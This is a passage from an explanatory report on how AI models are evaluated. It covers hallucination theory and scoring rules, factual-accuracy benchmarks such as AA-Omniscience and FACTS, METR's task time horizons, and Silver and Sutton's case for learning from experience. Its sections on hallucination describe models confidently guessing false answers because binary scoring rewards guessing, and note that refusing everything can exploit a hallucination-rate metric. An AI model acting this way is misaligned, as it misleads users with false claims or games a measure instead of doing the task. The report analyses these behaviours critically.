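The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the cutoff and how often those responses occur in the training text. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities. The sorting error remains, and it must be large for facts that the model cannot learn.

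A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the share of false responses is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of people's birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training.

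This result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample leaves out. If many items turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. The bound includes a correction for sample size, which is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million. The bound is therefore of little use for small datasets.

Models also make mistakes when the question contains all the information they need. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

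The theory does little to define what makes a statement true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as anything in the source documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version assumes that responses have already been divided into valid and false ones. Neither version gives a model a way to check facts for itself, and Richard Sutton considers this inability a basic weakness of language models.

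Hallucinations are not inevitable, though. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise responds "I don't know" never hallucinates. It would predict ordinary text poorly, but post-training could teach a language model to abstain in a similar way.

Kalai and colleagues say this hasn't happened because of how tests are scored. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

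This part of the argument is based on reasoning about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not run an experiment that trained the same model under two scoring rules to see whether one version hallucinated less. OpenAI's two small models fit the explanation, but they may differ in many other ways.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is:

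c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when c equals t, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above t.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline. At 90% confidence it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

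Applied to OpenAI's two small models, four thresholds give these scores per 100 questions:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 or more, both models would have scored higher by answering nothing.

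These figures assume that the models would give the same answers under every penalty. A model told the threshold should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, which is one reason Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state it. One model could then be the best at every threshold. If the instructions don't state the penalty, the ranking depends on which penalty the tester chose.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong answer in a quiz, and regulators who require accuracy also have to weigh such differences.

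### Tests that count false answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, chose a penalty of one point. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The score is:

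100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Refusals and partly right answers count as zero. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a positive score means the model gave more right answers than wrong. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that launched Artificial Analysis' test of the same name, reported that only three of 36 models scored above zero in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 got more answers right, at 39% compared with Claude's 36%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, compared with Claude's 48%.

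Scores are now much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised test introduced in October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, while Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. The revision lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the improvement. Developers don't seem to have gained much by training on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

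Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Since its overall score is 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 is therefore better than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable. That is fair for difficult questions, but the test was not designed to measure reliability on easy ones. The headline also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of only 4%.

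Google DeepMind's FACTS suite covers more kinds of factual work. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests: recall without tools, web search, questions about images, and long answers based on a supplied document. The main score is the average accuracy across the four, with no extra penalty for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro led in December 2025 with a score of 68.8.

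This main score leaves out how often a model is right when it chooses to answer. On the recall test, OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-5 by 57.0% to 55.7%, but o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%.

Scoring rules don't explain every disagreement between the two tests. GPT-5.1 came second on AA-Omniscience in 2025, ahead of GPT-5, but scored lower than GPT-5 on all four parts of FACTS. A model's rank on one set of factual questions is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another.

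Kalai and colleagues wanted the main leaderboards to stop rewarding guesses, because a few specialised tests would have little influence. That has begun to happen. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped three tests, including the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, from version 4.0 of its main index and added AA-Omniscience. In October 2026 the index still included a test of recall and hallucination, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

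### Do larger models make fewer false claims?

Larger models generally answer more factual questions correctly. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of the models below, but Wei and colleagues treat the second model in each pair as larger. The last column shows the hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, calculated from the SimpleQA results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate |
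|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 69% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 84% |

A model's share of false answers equals the share of questions it doesn't get right multiplied by its hallucination rate. Both GPT-4o models guessed almost every time, so the larger one, which knew more, gave fewer false answers. Claude 3 Opus also knew more than Haiku, but its hallucination rate was more than twice as high, so it gave nearly twice as many false answers.

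Artificial Analysis also found in 2025 that larger models tended to score higher on accuracy but not always on the combined score. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a higher combined score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly, and its 26% hallucination rate implies that it gave false answers to 22%. GPT-5 gave false answers to about 49%.

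OpenAI argues that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little ability has to estimate whether it has enough to answer.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in August that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, came within one point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion, on Artificial Analysis' general index. Facts may be harder to fit into a small model than general skills, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact from a general pattern.

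In March 2026, Kirgis observed in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that more capable models tended to have higher hallucination rates, and that GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. He also thought reasoning made the problem worse. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had suggested instead that reasoning might help a model recognise when it doesn't know something, because the o1 models declined more questions than the GPT-4o models.

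Capable models differ greatly in how often they guess, so the latest results don't support a fixed trade-off between ability and restraint. Carbon leads both the general index and AA-Omniscience and has a hallucination rate of 11%, while Fable's figures imply about 69%. This gap suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train their models.

### What changes when a model can search

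Most fact tests withhold search tools, but many users have them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test by the start-up Oumi for the New York Times. Oumi put the SimpleQA questions to Google's search page and checked the AI-written summaries. It found that 85% were correct in October, with Gemini 2, and 91% the following February, with Gemini 3. Sims's *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* reports that, in Google's internal testing, Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without search. The comparison is rough, since the two tests may have used different questions.

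FACTS also suggests that search makes up for much of what a model can't recall. GPT-5 mini got 16% right on the recall test and 68% on the search test, while Gemini 3 Pro got 76% and 84%. The two tests use different questions, but the gap between these models is much smaller when they can search.

When a system can use search, the test also measures whether it can find the right page and read it correctly. In one case, Google's system found a suitable tourism site but named the wrong river near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Correct answers also became harder to verify, because the linked pages did not fully support 56% of them under Gemini 3, up from 37% under Gemini 2.

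Google called the study flawed, saying that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also used its own AI model to check the answers, and that model can make mistakes.

Knowledge remains useful even when a model can search. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that searches for the wrong thing because it takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means "Model Context Protocol". Kalai and colleagues add that if a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

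Models can rank differently on tests with and without sources. According to Hindustan Times, Google says that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests. But Carbon has the higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Both results could be right, because recalling facts and basing claims on retrieved sources are different skills.

### Long answers

In most of these tests, the answer is a name, a date or a number, but many people ask for explanations and summaries. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that answer short questions accurately are also accurate in long answers.

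*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on 600 queries. It compared their answers when the same facts were requested on their own and as part of more complex requests, and the answers often did not match. A model might give Einstein's year of birth correctly when asked for it alone, then get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also varied with a fact's position in the answer, and right and wrong answers tended to come in runs.

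Long answers give a model more chances to be wrong. If each claim were 98% likely to be right and errors were independent, an answer with 50 claims would be free of errors only 36% of the time. This figure would be different if errors cluster, so testers need to check long answers directly.

Measuring reliability also requires checking what an answer leaves out. In the FACTS image test, a response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of the known ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered enough of the facts in 68% of cases, compared with 60% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often, in 65% of cases compared with 59%. The automatic judge's estimates of coverage had a rank correlation of only 0.64 with human ratings, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between models.

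### Refusing to answer and acting on what is known

A score that penalises errors can reward a model for refusing to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored zero on AA-Omniscience and come fourth of the 36 models in 2025. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions. The best models now score around 50, so a score of zero is far less competitive.

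The hallucination rate is easier to exploit, because a model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its overall score is not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Factual reliability is also a poor guide to whether a model can carry out a task. In 2025 MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' general index and poorly on AA-Omniscience, while Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. Carbon leads both benchmarks in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it is worse at programming than Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It also trails Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro on knowledge work.

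A penalty for wrong answers also suits some tasks better than others. Artificial Analysis points out that when a model is writing new software, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run the code, see the error and ask for another version. An agent can do the same by itself, so it may still finish the job after a first mistake.

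## Task duration: how the time horizon is measured, 2025

In March 2025 METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed measuring agents by the length of the tasks they complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour.

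### The tasks and the people who timed them

The original suite had about 170 tasks from three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

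One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four files, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure early models such as GPT-3, which scored zero on the other two sets.

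To time the longer tasks, METR recruited professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR paid them bonuses for success and speed. METR staff timed the SWAA tasks with a more precise tool. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted model performance better, because people's completion times tend to differ by multiples. Researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each RE-Bench task has a fixed length of eight hours, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people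 who worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and the failures were left out when calculating how long tasks take. If the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, the recorded times are too short, and so are the models' horizons. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures because many had causes that don't apply to models. For example, the payment scheme made it worthwhile to give up early and start another task. METR paid people to work for up to eight hours on a task, but when the researchers calculated the participants' horizon in the same way as the models', it was only about an hour and a half, which they consider artificially low.

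### From test results to a horizon

Each agent attempted each task about eight times, using a harness that let it run Python code and other commands. METR counted every run as a success or failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR set a pass mark based on human performance.

It then fitted a curve for each model:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in the statistics of testing, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. On this axis, one minute is as far from two minutes as four hours is from eight. The fitted values of h and b are those that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%, so h is the 50% horizon.

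Some tasks are variants of one another, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR groups these into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### The first results

The March 2025 version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, at around 50 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, cites 59 minutes from the same research. A later version added OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, so the longest horizon grew about 3,300-fold in roughly six years.

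Kwa and colleagues estimated the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) still found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 after it moved to a larger task suite. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. Exponential growth is therefore not built into the method.

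The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for models, so an unusually easy selection of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon but might barely change the doubling time. The scoring rule also affects the horizon. When Kwa and colleagues used continuous scores instead of pass or fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours.

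Kwa and colleagues also examined whether the trend depended on the tasks being tidier than real work. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a point for each of 16 kinds of "messiness" it had, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. For HCAST tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But agents improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is only limited evidence about real work, because no task scored above 8, and they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

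METR also checked the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Inaccurate human times may explain some of the difference. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who knew the code. When METR's contractors tried four problems rated at under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easiest problems take longer than their ratings, the measured horizons of weaker models are too short and growth looks too fast.

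### Human labour, not running time

The horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace in a single task at a given success rate. A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person an hour, not to how long an agent can work by itself. Nguyen and Fithian note that the method ignores how long the AI takes. An agent would have the same horizon whether it finished in five minutes or ran all night.

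Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of successful AI runs with the pay of a software engineer earning about $144 an hour. More than 80% of the runs cost less than a tenth of what the engineer would have cost for the same task.

The amount of labour also depends on which person the model replaces. METR gave its contractors several problems from one of its own software projects, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. The models failed it in all 30 runs, which is less surprising if it counts as a 90-minute task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares the horizon to the work of a new employee or an outside contractor. If the same ratio, which comes from only four comparisons, held for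 longer tasks, eight hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer about 30 to 90 minutes.

### How duration and reliability are linked

Many users need much better than even odds. METR rearranges its curve to give the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For a success rate of 80%, the term in brackets is 0.25, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. This is roughly true of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was 15 minutes. A smaller b means a flatter curve and a larger gap between the two horizons.

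Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The two grew at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days. METR uses 50% as its main threshold because, as Ord explains, it is the easiest level to estimate reliably.

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler link between duration and reliability. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The result is

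success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and failing any step meant failing the task.

In this model, the 80% horizon is always 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

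For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. Ord fitted his curve to six agents and judged that it matched the data about as well as METR's curve, with one fewer number to estimate. He presented the result as suggestive because he had not made a formal statistical comparison.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits the model less well. METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original suite at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, which implies that b is about 0.58. The table shows the task length at which each formula predicts a given success rate.

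| Success rate | METR's curve | Ord's model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31.5 hours | 9.6 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The difference at 80% doesn't show which formula is better, because METR's 27 minutes also comes from a fitted curve. METR later found that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten its curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. This may also partly explain why the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon less than doubled.

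At a 99% success rate, the two curves' predictions differ nearly 40-fold, and neither is a measurement. Kwa and colleagues warn that measuring success rates of 95% or more requires very large sets of tasks with almost no scoring errors. If an agent fails one of 100 tasks, wrongly marking one success as a failure doubles its apparent failure rate. METR's suite is far too small to show which curve is right at 99%, so neither should guide a decision about work that must succeed that often.

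### Do steps fail independently?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply similar reasoning to steps instead of minutes. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of error doesn't depend on earlier steps, and it never repairs a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

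A model that gets 90% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy, the same chance applies to a task of 69 steps, and at 99.9%, to one of 693 steps. A gain from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the longest task the model can complete half the time ten times longer. Scores on short tasks can therefore level off while the time horizon keeps doubling.

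Sinha and colleagues then tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had been constant, that result would mean it got at most about 95.5% of steps right. But it started close to 100%, and the researchers found that accuracy fell from turn to turn.

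To find out why accuracy fell during long conversations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with their own. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the decline was partly due to the length of the conversation. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more new mistakes the models made. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were largely unaffected by length, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate.

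Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The assumption of independent steps is therefore poor for models that answer directly but better for reasoning models.

Model size still had a clear effect. Within each family, larger models lasted for more turns, even though several smaller ones were already nearly perfect at a single step. Reasoning had an even larger effect on how many steps a model could perform in one turn. At 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, managed at most six steps, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

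Adding numbers is much simpler than software work, and in this test any mistake fails the whole run. Agents on METR's tasks can often see an error message and try something else. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, and the later model o1 in 2 of 32. Better recovery from mistakes can lengthen the horizon even if the model makes as many mistakes as before.

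Ord later withdrew his hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a horizon curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 38% for four-hour tasks and 25% for eight-hour tasks. If the failure rate were the same across all tasks, a 38% success rate at four hours would imply 15% at eight. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to become more reliable as tasks get longer because nearly all its successes at eight hours come from the easier kind of task.

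Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao argues that repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between the two explanations. In METR's data, these runs showed no clear sign of falling risk for any model, but the analysis depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

All of METR's original tasks involved software, research or closely related reasoning. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) extended the method to other kinds of work using existing benchmarks. For several benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks and calculated the time horizon that would produce that score. Some of the times for humans to complete tasks were also estimates, and METR warns that the result for any one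 benchmark is noisy.

Time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, and they doubled every two to six months, so the original findings for software were not unusual.

Horizons for visual computer use, such as operating ordinary programs through the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. A model with a 100-minute horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on computer use. Horizons grew about as fast in both areas, so computer use was roughly two years behind.

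Poor mouse control may be one reason that time horizons were short on the two computer-use benchmarks. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of them, reports that inaccurate clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. But horizons were also short on WebArena, the other benchmark, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text.

The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

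The method only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Questions about videos did not meet this condition. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. But a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments, and a person can skip through the rest.

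Pay was no better a substitute for human time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success was not significantly related to the job's price. In such cases, METR suggests reporting an ordinary percentage score or measuring how much faster people work with AI.

The comparison also leaves out most kinds of work. METR points out that these benchmarks test few of the skills required in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

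## Learning from experience: the proposal of Silver and Sutton, 2025 to 2026

A time horizon shows how much work a model can do when tested, but not whether the model improves by doing that work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published in April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that such improvement is the key to further progress. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Silver, his former doctoral student, led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind.

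### Why human data might run out

Silver and Sutton give two reasons to expect smaller gains from human data. Developers have used, or will soon have used, most of the high-quality material that could improve a strong model. And a model that learns by imitating people can't learn what nobody knows yet, such as a theorem no one has proved. They also doubt that a fixed method of generating artificial data would help for long, because an improving model would outgrow it. An agent's own experience can remain useful as the agent improves, because a stronger agent attempts harder things and learns from the results.

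They describe progress from human data alone as "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements of the slowdown.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

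AlphaProof still had human help in learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that it combines a pre-trained language model with a reinforcement learning algorithm. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this method because a proof checker can determine quickly and with certainty whether a proof is correct, whereas it may take years to find out whether a business plan or a medical treatment works.

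### What an experiential agent would do differently

Silver and Sutton expect the new agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. First, the agents would learn from one continuous stream of experience, whereas a chatbot works in short episodes and carries little from one to the next. A health agent, for example, could follow a user's sleep, exercise and diet for months and recommend something that would help only later.

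Agents would also act on the world and observe the results, instead of mainly exchanging text with a user. They might run code, operate ordinary computer programs, monitor sensors or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Silver and Sutton propose rewarding AI agents based on the consequences of their actions. In much current training, a person judges an answer before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits a model to ideas the judge already recognises as good. They call rewards based on consequences "grounded". For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who ate the cake and reported whether it tasted good, rather than from an expert who only read the recipe. A health agent's reward could be based on resting heart rate, and a language tutor's on exam results.

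Finally, agents would plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and would correct these predictions as results come in. They might also reason in ways that don't resemble human language. Silver and Sutton worry that a model trained to copy human reasoning will copy its mistakes. For example, a model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits.

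The proposal leaves open how an agent stores what it learns. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that the agent may change its parameters or simply adapt "in-context", using the information in its context.

### Sutton's Shanghai speech and two new companies

Sutton returned to the argument on 17 July 2026, in a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to the Chinese news report *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026), he called current AI very useful but said the industry confuses the scale of computing with intelligence, which he defined as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour. By this definition, a larger model that knows more isn't necessarily more intelligent. Sutton also said that language models have no goals, can't check facts for themselves and pass on human knowledge without discovering any of their own.

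Both men have founded companies to pursue their approach. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, plans to use reinforcement learning to build superintelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment, at a valuation of $5 billion. Four of the six "cofounders" it added by September had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

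Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their target as a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. They believe the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximate picture of the world. Parameters and power are easy to measure, but the target includes no number for how well the mind should keep learning.

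### A source of learning without a unit

Silver and Sutton's original proposal has the same gap, because it describes where learning should come from but offers no unit for measuring it. Their chart of AI's history is only a sketch, and it shows the share of the field's effort and computation that goes into reinforcement learning. That share is an input, like training compute.

To measure progress in Silver and Sutton's terms, one could count how much an agent practises, test how quickly it learns something unfamiliar, or track how much it improves after release. These measures could give very different results, because an agent may need a great deal of practice to learn slowly, or may learn quickly but forget everything when the session ends.

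### Counting practice

AlphaProof's practice amounted to 100 million proofs. Proofs and software projects aren't comparable units of practice, so researchers usually measure it by the compute used for reinforcement learning.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, examined how performance rises with this compute. They set aside 1,000 problems of the same kind as the training problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each one 16 times, and they recorded the average success rate. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

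R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the maximum success rate the model approaches as compute increases. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain by 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). If B is 1, it reaches 40% at 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% at 30,000 and 56% at 90,000, so the first tripling of training adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 6.

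The formula also shows why the amount of practice is a poor measure of ability. Two training methods can use the same compute and have different ceilings, and the one that is ahead early may end up behind. The size of the starting model also affected how much it gained from practice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, summarises the experiments, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It reports that, with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, a large mixture-of-experts model matched and then overtook an 8-billion-parameter model.

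Developers can use such curves to predict how a training run will continue, at least a short way ahead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly and predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the compute covered by that data. Their predictions were less reliable in coding and planning.

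### How little a reward teaches

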